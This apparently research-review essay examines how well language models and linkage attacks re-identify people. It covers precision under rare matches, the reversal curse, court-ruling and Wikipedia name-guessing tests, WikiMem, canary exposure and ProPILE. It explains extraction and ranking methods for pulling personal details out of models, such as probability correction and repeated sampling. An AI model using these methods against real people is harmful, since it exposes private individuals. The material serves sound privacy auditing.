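So far nearly every target has had a true match in the pool. In an open world many have none, and each of them is a chance for the attacker to name the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of targets who have a match. The attacker's performance comes down to recall, counted over matchable targets only, and two error rates:

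- The wrong match rate is the share of matchable targets for whom the attacker names somebody else.
- The false identification rate is the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker names anyone at all.

Precision is then

π × recall / (π × recall + π × wrong match rate + (1 − π) × false identification rate)

Suppose an attacker with a recall of 0.4, a wrong match rate of 0.1 and a false identification rate of 0.05 goes after 10,000 targets. If half of them are matchable, the attacker names 2,000 people correctly, gives 500 matchable people the wrong name and names 250 people who have no match. Precision is 2,000 out of 2,750, or 73 percent. If only one target in a hundred is matchable, the same method gives 40 correct names, 10 wrong names for matchable people and 495 names for people with no match. Precision falls to 40 out of 545, or 7 percent. To get back to 73 percent, the attacker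 would have to cut the false identification rate from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent.

Shortlists do worse, because a plain ranking returns a list even for targets who have no match. Suppose an attacker's method has the 80 percent top-15 rate from the Reddit test, and again only one target in a hundred is matchable. The 10,000 targets produce 10,000 lists, of which 80 contain the right person. The attacker has 150,000 entries to check and, if similarity scores are the only guide, hardly any idea which to check first.

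Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about attackers' chances. They calculate that their method would still find 9 percent of matchable users at 90 percent precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. But that would require a false identification rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 unmatchable users. A single wrong guess among those 5,000 would have brought precision down to about 4 percent. So the 9 percent must be users who scored higher than every unmatchable user in the test, and 5,000 users are too few to show that only about one in a million would score as high. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

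Wen and Li also looked at 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They found matches that held up in repeated runs for 43 of them, or 3.4 percent. On the invented interviews, the five best configurations named the right person 47 to 48 percent of the time. The models and procedures differed, but part of the gap is probably because everyone behind the invented interviews had described themselves publicly online, while many of Anthropic's interviewees may have left little for a search to find.

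### How often suspected matches turn out to be right

Field tests give a rougher but more realistic picture, because the attackers in them had to work with real registers. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, collected the results of earlier tests in which someone checked the suspected matches:

| Data | Suspected matches | Confirmed |
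|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions, matched to a marketing file | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey, matched to web information | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey, matched to commercial data | 50 | 14 (28%) |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| The same survey with more precise geography | 42 | 18 (43%) |
| Washington State hospital records | 35 | 8 (23%) |

The average, weighted by the number of matches, is 23 percent. Branson and colleagues treat this as an upper bound at best, because the testers may have checked only the matches they felt sure of.

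The Washington figure looks like a mistake. It refers to Sweeney's 35 matches, but she explained in 2013 that a reporter chose 15 of them to pursue by phone, so the reporter never pursued at least 20 of the 27 unconfirmed matches. Sweeney later wrote that an independent third party verified all the matches as correct. The average stays at 23 percent if the study is left out and rises to 35 percent if all 35 matches are counted as right, so most suspected matches were wrong in either case.

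A suspected match with a 23 percent chance of being right is about as reliable as a random pick from a list of four names that certainly includes the right one. The list is more useful, because an attacker who rules out the first name still has three to try.

Branson and colleagues tested whether 500 American patients could be re-identified from an anonymised report of an eye-drop trial. The investigators found six suspected matches, all low-confidence, after about 24 hours of work for each. That much work costs far more than $4 a person, but the comparison isn't fair because the trial report had been carefully anonymised, while the Hacker News users had spent years writing about themselves. All the tests also predate the current models, so the time they took is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need now.

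### When the whole shortlist shares a secret

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to know which candidate is the right one. El Emam and colleagues give a table of invented laboratory records that includes five men born in 1967. An attacker who knows that one of the patients, Almond Zipf, is a man born that year can't tell which of the five records is his. But all five men had a creatine kinase test, which doctors often order for people with symptoms of a heart attack, so the attacker learns that Zipf had one. Four of the five results are between 68 and 82, so his is probably in that range.

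Statisticians call this attribute disclosure, as opposed to identity disclosure, where the attacker finds the person's own record. k-anonymity doesn't prevent it, because the five records meet the common threshold of five and the attacker still learns the secret. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires every such group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive field. Zipf's group has only one kind of test, so it fails even with l set to 2. But a group with five different cancers would pass with l set to 5 and still reveal that everyone in it has cancer.

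A top-K count misses this harm because it depends only on the length of the list. If 200 men matched Zipf's description and all had the same test, he would count as safe with K set to 5, even though the attacker would learn just as much about him. Someone whose five candidate records show five unrelated conditions would count as exposed, but the attacker would learn much less. The harm depends on how far the candidates' records agree and how unusual the shared detail is. If nearly all men of Zipf's age had the test, the records would add little to what the attacker could already guess.

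An attacker who starts from a record and has a list of names can harm people the record isn't about. In the Ontario example, the journalist may call three grieving families unconnected to the report before reaching the right one. An attacker who doesn't check may attach the record to the wrong person. When Wen and Li's models had the right name in their search results but did not choose it, they named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time. Top-K counts do not include the people harmed in these ways.

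## What takes the place of the record, the known details and the register in a language model

In every attack so far, the attacker had a record to work on, such as a hospital file, a forum post or an interview. Some of the attacks used language models, but only to read records from elsewhere. When the concern is what a model absorbed from its training text, the model itself takes the place of the released records, and only some parts of a linkage attack still apply.

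| Part of the attack | In Weld's case | Does a language model have one? | What comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released record | His entries in the insurance file | No | The weights hold traces of the training text but no separate entry for each person. The attacker sees only answers. |
| Quasi-identifiers | Birth date, sex and ZIP code | Yes | The details about the person that the attacker types into the prompt |
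| Register | The Cambridge voter list | No | A list of names that the attacker brings along, or whatever names the model produces |
| Similarity score | An exact match on three fields | Roughly | The probability that the model gives each name after the details, or how often the name comes up in repeated answers |
| True match | Weld himself | For some people | The person the training text described, if it described one |

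A language model has no rows in which to count the people who share a combination of details, so the g-distinct count has no equivalent. A top-K rate can still work because it needs only a ranking of names.

The ranking is less reliable than a distance between two records, because a model gives common names a fairly high probability after almost any text. "John Smith" may therefore outrank the right person whatever the training data contained. An attacker can partly correct for this by comparing each name's probability after the details with its probability after a neutral prompt. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the attacker has to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

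### From details to a name, and from a name to details

Record linkage starts from details and ends with a person, as when the stranger tried to find a vet's name after hearing about the vet's evidence at a planning inquiry. Most language-model audits start from a person and look for details. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave the model a name and checked whether it produced the right email address. A correct answer reveals something about the person but doesn't identify them, because the auditor already knows who they are.

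A model that can give people's details from their names can't necessarily identify people from their details, partly because most details apply to many people. Suppose a county has 40 vets and a model gives the right occupation for each. An audit that starts from names would score 40 out of 40, but the word "vet" alone would leave a stranger with 40 candidates.

The other reason is how language models learn. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on invented facts about invented celebrities. Some facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always in the same order, and the researchers then asked the model about it in both directions.

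| Order in the training text | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues trained models on facts that put the name before the description, then prompted them with the description. They compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data and found no detectable difference, so an attacker who ranked all the names by probability would have had a top-K rate close to chance for any K.

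*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to the direction of training. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a sentence in which A comes before B trains it to predict B from A but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in only one order leaves the reverse unlearned.

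Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79 percent of the time. This produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it got 33 percent right, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough to count. This test is weaker than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and its privacy training may have made it withhold some answers. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

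Scaling up ordinary training probably won't remove the problem for most people. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that it persists even with trillions of training tokens and attribute it to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most rarely do. A celebrity's details appear on the web in many different orders, but a private person's may appear only once, and so in only one order.

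Some training methods do teach a model a fact in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in from the words on either side. On the invented celebrities, a model trained this way answered 86.4 percent of the reversed questions, while a model given ordinary training scored close to zero. When the hidden words never included the answer to the reversed question, the score fell to 0 percent. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. If that is right, an audit that finds one entry has not tested for the other.

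For well-documented facts, the gap in recent models is much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. On the facts that their test counted as stored in GPT-5, the model correctly answered 82.9 percent of questions that followed the source text's order and 74 percent of reversed ones. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

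Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions as multiple choice, with the right answer among four options. In this format, the reversed questions were no harder than the others, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. So an attacker may get more out of a model by giving it a list of names than by asking it to produce one. This seems to contradict Berglund and colleagues, whose model could not distinguish the right name from a random one. The results probably differ because their invented facts existed in only one order, while most facts on Wikipedia appear in both orders somewhere in the training data.

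People who are rarely mentioned fall in between. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in their sample, and 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3 percent of the facts it had stored from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6 percent from the most-visited. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is much more prominent than a local news story, so these figures are probably too high for most of the people in a model's training data.

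Whether linkage is the harder direction depends on whether the name or the details come first in the training text. "Local vet Jane Doe told the inquiry" puts the occupation before the name, and "Jane Doe qualified as a vet in 2009" puts it after. A long article that repeats the name trains the model in both directions.

An attacker with a register can also get around the reversal curse by asking the model about every name on it. For the Cambridge voter list, that would mean asking 54,805 questions of the form "What does this person do, and where?" and keeping the names whose answers fit the details already known. But a model will often give a plausible answer about somebody it has no information on, so some of the names would fit by accident.

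### Naming people in court rulings and on Wikipedia

The closest existing test of the linkage direction uses rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which publishes them without the parties' names. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) worked with the court to test whether language models could supply the names. The ruling is the record, the facts in it are the quasi-identifiers, and the model takes the place of the voter list.

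Researchers gave models 7,673 court rulings from 2019. Only the court knows who the parties are, so it checked the guesses that looked plausible. Two small models built for legal text identified one person, and no other model identified anyone. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, received only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it usually answered that it didn't know.

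The same team also took 10,000 biographies from English Wikipedia and replaced each person's name with a mask. A program reworded every sentence so that a model could not succeed just by completing a passage memorised word for word. Each model read the first 1,000 characters of each biography and made five guesses at the name.

The main score counts a biography as a success if any part of the name matches in any of the five guesses, so "Max Orwell" would count for George Orwell. GPT-4 scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.52, while always guessing the five most common English first names and surnames scored 0.11. A second score gives surnames about two-thirds of the weight. On that score, GPT-4 got 0.65 and the common-name guesses got 0.04. Given both scores, GPT-4 must have matched the surname for about 62 percent of the biographies, and the common-name guesses for almost none.

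Nyffenegger and colleagues concede that a surname may not identify a person when both it and the first name are common, and they recommend checking the guesses by hand.

The two kinds of text gave such different results partly because they open differently. A biography usually begins by stating what the person is known for. In the example that Nyffenegger and colleagues print, the first sentence describes a 16th president of the United States who was assassinated in 1865. Their example of a ruling opens with the names of judges, a debt enforcement office and case numbers. The two models that identified someone could read no more than 768 tokens, roughly a page, so they probably saw little beyond the opening.

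The training data also differed. Wikipedia is a standard part of it, and an article about a person repeats the name many times among the details. A ruling never contains the name, so a model would have to combine the ruling with news coverage to find it. Nyffenegger and colleagues found that one news article was not enough, because each mentioned different facts about the person.

Fame is a less certain explanation. GPT-4 did well on people with long Wikipedia pages, who are presumably mentioned in more texts than the parties to an average lawsuit. But within the Wikipedia set, scores did not rise with page views. All the pages were longer than 4,000 characters, so the comparison left out the most obscure people.

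A smaller test shows how much depended on the missing news coverage. The researchers matched seven rulings to newspaper articles by hand, which took a lot of work, and collected about 100 articles on each case. On their own, the models named none of the seven people. The researchers then built a system that summarised the ruling, searched the articles together with 1,000 unrelated ones, and passed the best five extracts to a model. With these extracts, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, though each gave the full name only once. A human had already solved these cases, and the researchers had found the articles partly by searching for the person's name. The result shows that a model can make the link when given the evidence, but it can't be used to estimate a re-identification rate for Swiss rulings in general.

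Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) repeats that finding. The finding is weak evidence about strong models, since the only strong one in the test was tested on 50 rulings and mostly gave no name. A model that gives no name may still be able to produce one. In Wen and Li's tests with invented interviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody when instructed to protect privacy, but its searches still brought up the right person for 62 percent of the interviews.

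It is also unclear how many of the 7,673 people anyone could have identified, so the single success can't be turned into a proper success rate. Later work has not solved this problem for court rulings. Slides on German verdicts from FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Deanonymisation risk of unstructured text* (2025) call controlled experiments on the risk "almost impossible".

One way to get a denominator is to use rulings whose parties are public. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, took 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights with the identifying details masked. Their system searched a collection of background documents and filled in the masks with its best guesses. A second program then ranked all 127 applicants' names. This is a top-K test in the original sense, with a register and K set to 10:

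| What the ranking program received | True name in the top 10 |
|---|---|
| The masked ruling | 28.3% |
| The ruling with masks filled in, without the original among the background documents | 29.1–37.0% |
| The ruling with masks filled in, with the original among the background documents | 57.5–61.4% |
| A random order | 7.9% |

Filling in the masks added little unless the system could find the original ruling. An attacker who has the original can read the name in it, so the last 40 percent of failures come from the program and don't measure the risk. The rulings are on the web with the names, and Charpentier and Lison warn that their models may have seen them in training.

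The best evidence that current models can name a person from details using memory alone comes from Wen and Li's invented interviews. With web search off, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified the person behind 15 to 28 percent of the interviews. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, did so for 2.8 percent.

Search records support the view that this is memory. In nearly half of their successes, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash had already typed the right name into a search by the time it first appeared in the results. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the two models still got about 80 percent right. On interviews where the name had appeared in the results first, they got 25 and 18 percent right without search.

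These rates are much higher than those in the Swiss rulings, but everyone interviewed had described themselves online, and the interviews were full of details about their work. The rate is probably far lower for people who have published nothing about themselves, but no test has measured it.

### Three meanings of K

Results like these are hard to compare because K can stand for different quantities. In record linkage, K is the number of people on the attacker's list. In an audit that starts from a name, K may be the number of candidate answers, as in WikiMem, which ranks the true answer against a fixed list. K may also be the number of queries, as in ProPILE, which counts how many it takes for the true answer to appear.

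An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Ema all appear in a model's training data, and K is 2 throughout.

- **People:** An attacker types in each person's details, without the name, and ranks the five names by how probable the model makes them. A person counts if their own name is in the first two.
- **Candidate answers:** An auditor types in each name, asks for the home town and ranks ten towns in the same way. A person counts if the true town is in the first two.
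- **Queries:** The auditor types in each name and asks for the town twice, sampling the answer each time. A person counts if the true town comes up at least once.

| Person | Rank of own name among 5 | Rank of true town among 10 | Chance of true town in one answer | Chance of true town in two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
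| Dev | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Ema | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| **People counted** | **2** | **4** | | **2.9 on average** |

The same model gives counts of 2, 4 and about 3. Only the first is the number of people whom a stranger could narrow down to two candidates, and it is no better than chance, since a random order would also put two of the five names in the first two places on average. The count of four towns is well above the one expected by chance, but it doesn't help a stranger who lacks the names.

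Ema's case shows why the direction of an audit matters. The model would name her first to someone who knew her details, yet both audits that start from her name suggest that she is among the safest of the five.

The counts also grow differently as K rises. Ranking all five names, or all ten towns, counts everyone. Asking ten times instead of twice would raise the third count only to about 4.3, because the model gives the wrong town nine times in ten for both Dev and Ema.

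When the attacker has no register, K can count the people on the shortlist or the queries to the model, and both counts matter. The stranger looking for the vet asked the model twenty times and got a shortlist of three names, including the right one. The vet's name came up in six of the twenty answers, so a stranger who asked only twice would have had about an even chance of seeing it.

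## Audits that rank the true answer against a fixed list

One of the audits of Ana and her four companions involved entering a name and ranking ten possible home towns. WikiMem, which Staufer introduced in 2025, does the same with real people and about a hundred possible answers. It ranks answers rather than people, but it already produces a rank for each person's true answer, which is most of what is needed to compute a top-K rate.

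### How WikiMem scores a fact

Each fact links a person, a property and a value, and comes from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Staufer kept the 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people and that fit into a sentence. They range from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions.

For each property, WikiMem has a plain sentence, such as "Jane Doe's occupation is vet", and ten rewordings of it. It also has 100 wrong values, or counterfactuals, taken from other people's entries. Software puts the true value and each wrong value into the sentence in turn and reads the probability the model assigns to each version, without asking the model to answer a question.

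As with names, raw probabilities favor common values, so WikiMem corrects them. It starts from the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sentence, so a low NLL means a probable sentence. The score of a value is

[NLL(generic) − NLL(name)] − α × average of [NLL(generic) − NLL(similar name)]

NLL(name) is computed on the sentence with the person's name, NLL(generic) on the same sentence about "This person", and NLL(similar name) on the same sentence with a garbled name such as "Enaj Doe" or "Jane Eod". The first bracket measures how much the name raises the probability of the value, which filters out values that would be likely for anyone. The other term subtracts the rise that a similar-looking name would produce, which should remove guesses based on how the name looks or sounds.

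Staufer sets α to 1, and at that setting NLL(generic) cancels out:

score = average NLL(similar name) − NLL(name)

The sentence about "This person" therefore does not affect the ranking. This matters little, because a value that is plausible for anyone is also probable after a garbled name. Suppose a model gives London a probability of 10 percent after "Jane Doe was born in" and 9 percent after the garbled names, while Leeds gets 4 percent and 0.5 percent. London is about 1.1 times as probable after the real name as after the garbled ones, and Leeds is 8 times as probable, so Leeds ranks higher.

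Garbling the name may not rule out all guesses based on the name itself, though. "Enaj" doesn't look like a woman's name, so a model that only infers from "Jane" that she is a woman could still get credit for knowing something about her.

A fact counts as memorised in a given wording if the true value ranks first. If a person has several true values, such as two occupations, only one of them needs to rank first.

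### What the published rates count

Of the 200 people in Staufer's test, half were well known and half less known, by a measure that combined Wikipedia page views, article length and the number of language editions. The test covered five properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. With 11 wordings each, that makes 55 sentences per person. These are the results for seven of the 15 open models:

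| Model | Rate, well known | People at zero | Rate, less known | People at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 10.2% | 6 of 100 | 4.4% | 31 of 100 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.3% | 0 | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 24.2% | 0 | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.4% | 0 | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 1 | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.3% | 0 | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 13 | 6.9% | 46 |

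Staufer describes the rule behind these rates in two ways. In one, the rate is the share of wordings in which the true value ranks first. In the other, a fact counts only if the true value ranks first in all 11 wordings. The figures for Pythia 410M rule out the second. Of the 100 less-known people, 31 had a rate of zero, so 69 had some success. Under the second rule, each of those 69 would have a rate of at least 20 percent (one fact in five), and the average over all 100 would be at least 13.8 percent. The published average is 4.4 percent.

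*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) later describes the rule as requiring a majority of wordings to succeed. That doesn't fit either, because success on six of the 11 wordings for one fact means success on 6 of a person's 55 sentences, and 69 such people would bring the average to at least 7.5 percent.

The 38.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B means that the true value ranked first in about 21 of the 55 sentences about a typical well-known person, not that the model had memorised 38.8 percent of the facts. The rate would be about the same if the true value ranked first in nearly every wording for two facts or in four of the 11 wordings for five facts, but an attacker could rely on the answers only in the first case.

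The number of people with no successes also needs to be compared with chance. A model that ranked the values at random would succeed on each sentence about once in 101 tries. Assuming one true value per property and independent results for each wording, about 58 people in 100 would have no success in 55 sentences. Mistral Small's count of 46 is not far below that, but Llama 3.1 8B's count of 3 is far below it. Having at least one success is weak evidence about any one person, because about 42 in 100 would have one by luck.

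Staufer also tried a lenient rule that counts a fact if any wording succeeds. Under this rule, Llama 3.1 8B scored over 80 percent on the well-known people. Most of the increase comes from facts that the model ranks first in some wordings but not in others. Little of it comes from the chance rate, which rises from 1 percent to as much as 10 percent.

Larger models don't always have higher rates. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the 8B model, and Pythia 12B did worse than Pythia 6.9B. When the true value ranked first, though, its lead over the best wrong value grew with model size. Staufer concludes that larger models may store facts more strongly without storing more of them. As in the Wikipedia tests, these rates are probably higher than they would be for most people in the training data.

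### From first place to the first K

WikiMem could become a top-K audit just by counting a fact when the true value ranks K-th or better instead of first. Staufer reports only first places, but the software already computes the full ranking.

The chance rate then becomes K/101 for someone with one true value. With two true values it nearly doubles, because either will do. Staufer and Morehouse found that public figures have 1.82 true values per property on average, so the middle column of this table is the more realistic one for them:

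| K | One true value, 100 wrong | Two true values, 100 wrong | Only two possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 18.7% | 100% |

The last column roughly corresponds to sex, since nearly all Wikidata entries give either male or female. Listing 100 wrong values doesn't help if most of them repeat the same two words. With K set to 2, any model would score close to 100 percent, even one whose training data didn't include the person's name, so raising K further would add nothing.

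WikiMem's correction causes a different kind of saturation at K = 1. If a model already gives "female" a probability of 50 percent after the garbled names, the real name can at most double that probability. A rare value could rise tenfold from a probability near zero and outrank it. This may be why sex had a low rate in Staufer's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, and a rate near zero in the version trained to follow instructions. Staufer suspects that the developers added safety constraints for this property. Either way, the low rate is poor evidence that the model lacks this information.

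Properties like this also do little to single people out, because even correct answers for everyone on a register would only cut it about in half.

### Exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted random secrets, called canaries, in training data and then checked how the trained model ranked them against alternatives. They needed a ranking because a raw probability depends on the model and on the phrase. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", whether or not either phrase was in its training data.

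*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on a small collection of financial news with the sentence "The random number is 281265017" added. Among all one billion nine-digit sequences, the model ranked the true one first and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

Their measure, exposure, is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

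A secret that ranks first among a billion candidates has an exposure of about 30, and each doubling of its rank lowers its exposure by 1. A top-K rate gives the same information in another form, because a secret is among the first K of N candidates exactly when its exposure is at least log₂(N/K). The highest possible exposure is 6.7 on a list of 101 values and 1 on a list of two.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out that a secret the model has not memorised ranks in the middle of the list on average, where exposure is about 1. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies exposure to models that predict people's movements, treats an exposure of 0 as no memorisation, but 0 means that the secret ranked last. On a two-value list, the highest possible exposure is no more than an unmemorised secret typically gets on a long list.

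Carlini and colleagues planted a secret number drawn at random, so the chance rate is exact and ranks consistently better than chance can only come from training. In WikiMem, by contrast, a model can work out a good deal about Jane Doe's language and citizenship from her name. Guessing therefore puts the true answer in the top K at least K/101 of the time, and possibly much more often.

A high rank also doesn't mean that the model will produce the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) makes this point about exposure and tests separately whether the model outputs the planted code. The model may assign higher probabilities to thousands of continuations that aren't on the list.

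### Commercial models

WikiMem needs the probability of a sentence the auditor has written. Chat services give probabilities only for text the model generates, and some give none. Staufer and Morehouse avoided this requirement by asking models to complete fragments. To test whether a model links Harry Potter with Hogwarts, they would send "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and ask for the corrected last word. They sent fragments ending in the first two characters of the true value and others ending in 20 random pairs of letters, each in five wordings. They then ranked the answers mainly by how often they came up.

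One audit tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok-3, on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models gave much more consistent answers about the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave dates of birth with a precision of at least 83 percent, more than guessing could achieve even with two of the digits supplied. For the invented names, consistent answers were often defaults, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

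In a second test, 303 residents of the EU entered their own names, chose three of 50 details and judged GPT-4o's answers. The top guess was right 45 percent of the time, and at least one of the guesses on display, of which there were up to five, was right 49 percent of the time. These are in effect a top-1 and a top-5 rate for answers, and the longer list adds very little. The average hides large differences between details:

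| Detail | People who chose it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

GPT-4o did best on the details that narrow down a population least. Of the 30 people who chose occupation, 25 said theirs was online, yet the model got only two right. Much of its success probably came from names. People who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background judged 50.3 percent of answers correct, compared with 28.4 percent for the others.

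Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing explains the high scores, because accuracy held up for less common traits such as blue eyes. But their prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, so a model that knows nothing about somebody will still complete "eye color is Bl" as "blue". Their comparison of each answer with the one for a generic person should remove part of this effect, but probably not all. The low scores are more convincing, since they occurred despite the hint. The low score for date of birth may be an exception, because the method often cuts off dates and answers of several words.

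*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, the follow-up by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that a correct answer alone can't show whether a model memorised a record, combined scattered clues, inferred the answer from a name or guessed the most common value. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may contain more information about ordinary people.

### When the list contains the answer

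A stranger who wants to know where Jane Doe was born doesn't have a list of 101 towns that is certain to include hers. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, treat this as a separate and stronger kind of attacker. They define three attacks:

- **Extraction:** The attacker knows nothing about the training text and collects whatever personal details the model produces.
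- **Reconstruction:** The attacker has a sentence from the training text with a detail blanked out and tries to fill the gap.
- **Inference:** The attacker also has a list of candidates for the gap, and the list always includes the right one.

Lukas and colleagues tried these attacks on GPT-2 models further trained on court rulings, company emails or reviews of healthcare providers. They left out details that the original GPT-2 could already supply, to isolate what this training added. Extraction from GPT-2 Large recovered 23 percent of the personal details in the rulings, and 30 percent of the details it produced were genuine. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record, cut both figures to about 3 percent. They found that the attacker with a list was significantly more powerful and could get information even from the models with this protection.

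Newer attacks have the model supply the list. In *R.R* (2025), short for Recollect and Rank, the attacker prompts the model to recall a passage with the personal details masked. Software then extracts the personal details from the recalled text, and the attack ranks them. The paper reports that earlier reconstruction methods, including that of Lukas and colleagues, had an accuracy below 10 percent. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) adds a correction much like WikiMem's. The attacker collects plausible answers from the model and ranks them by how much more probable each is after a prompt about the target than after a neutral one such as "The date of birth is". A top-K rate for either attack would count a person only if the model had generated the true answer itself.

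The more possible answers a fixed list omits, the more it overstates the model's ability to re-identify someone. Suppose there are 30,000 possible birthplaces and a model ranks Jane Doe's true one 300th, perhaps because it has learned roughly which region she comes from. About 1 percent of the other towns rank above hers. If the auditor draws 100 wrong towns at random, there is a 37 percent chance that hers ranks above all of them. With K set to 10, she would count as re-identified almost every time. But ranking in the top 10 of 101 towns corresponds roughly to ranking in the top 3,000 of 30,000, which would not help a stranger find her.

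The same arithmetic supports the defense that such audits give an upper bound on the top-K rate over all 30,000 towns. Adding more wrong towns can push the true one down the ranking but never up, so if it isn't among the first K on the short list, it can't be among the first K on the full list.

The bound holds only for the same prompts and the same score. An attacker who samples answers works with raw probabilities, and for a property such as sex these may favor the true value more than WikiMem's corrected score does. A different prompt might also extract more information, although adding true facts about the person to WikiMem's sentences lowered WikiMem's rates. The bound also assumes that the attacker starts from a name, so it would not cover someone like Ema.

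Within those limits, a low rate is more informative than a high one. Mistral Small's 6.9 percent for less-known people implies that a stranger using the same sentences would rarely learn their details. Llama 3.1 8B's 22.4 percent could mean that the model would readily give those details to anyone who asked, or that it would almost never produce them without the list.

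## Audits that count queries until the true answer appears

Unlike WikiMem, some audits work without a list of possible answers. They measure the probability that the model will answer with the true detail, and from that calculate how many times a stranger would have to ask to get it.

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first paper to express this as a share of people. Its test is now mainly of historical interest because the model it tested was small even for its time, but later audits still use the same idea.

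### ProPILE

Kim and colleagues designed ProPILE so that people could check what a model reveals about them. The user enters some of their own details, and the tool puts them into a sentence that stops just before the missing one, such as "Please contact Jane Doe by email address". The model continues the sentence. If the service reports probabilities, ProPILE uses them to calculate the probability of the true detail. Call it p. For a budget of k queries, the measure is

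γ(k) = (number of people whose p is above 1/k) / (number of people tested)

A detail with a probability of 1/k comes up once in k answers on average. If the model assigns a probability above 1 percent to the true phone number of one person in a hundred, γ(100) is 0.01.

Kim and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta whose training data included the Pile. They searched the Pile for documents that contain a name, phone number, email address and postal address, and collected 10,000 sets of these details. Software did the matching, so some of the 10,000 "people" are businesses. In the only successful case they print in full, the model was given the name Hotel Staubbach and its phone number, and produced hotel@staubbach.com. They chose a business to avoid exposing anyone, but hotels shouldn't count toward a share of people, and the address is easy to guess from the name.

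The paper plots γ in a chart without stating its values, and says only that it rises gradually with k. It does state the results of a second test, which used beam search. This method keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step and returns the same answer every time.

| What the model got right | Share of the 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Whole email address | 0.29% |
| The part of the email address before the @ | 9.05% |
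| Area code of the phone number | 17.68% |
| First seven of ten digits | 1.12% |
| First nine of ten digits | 0.12% |

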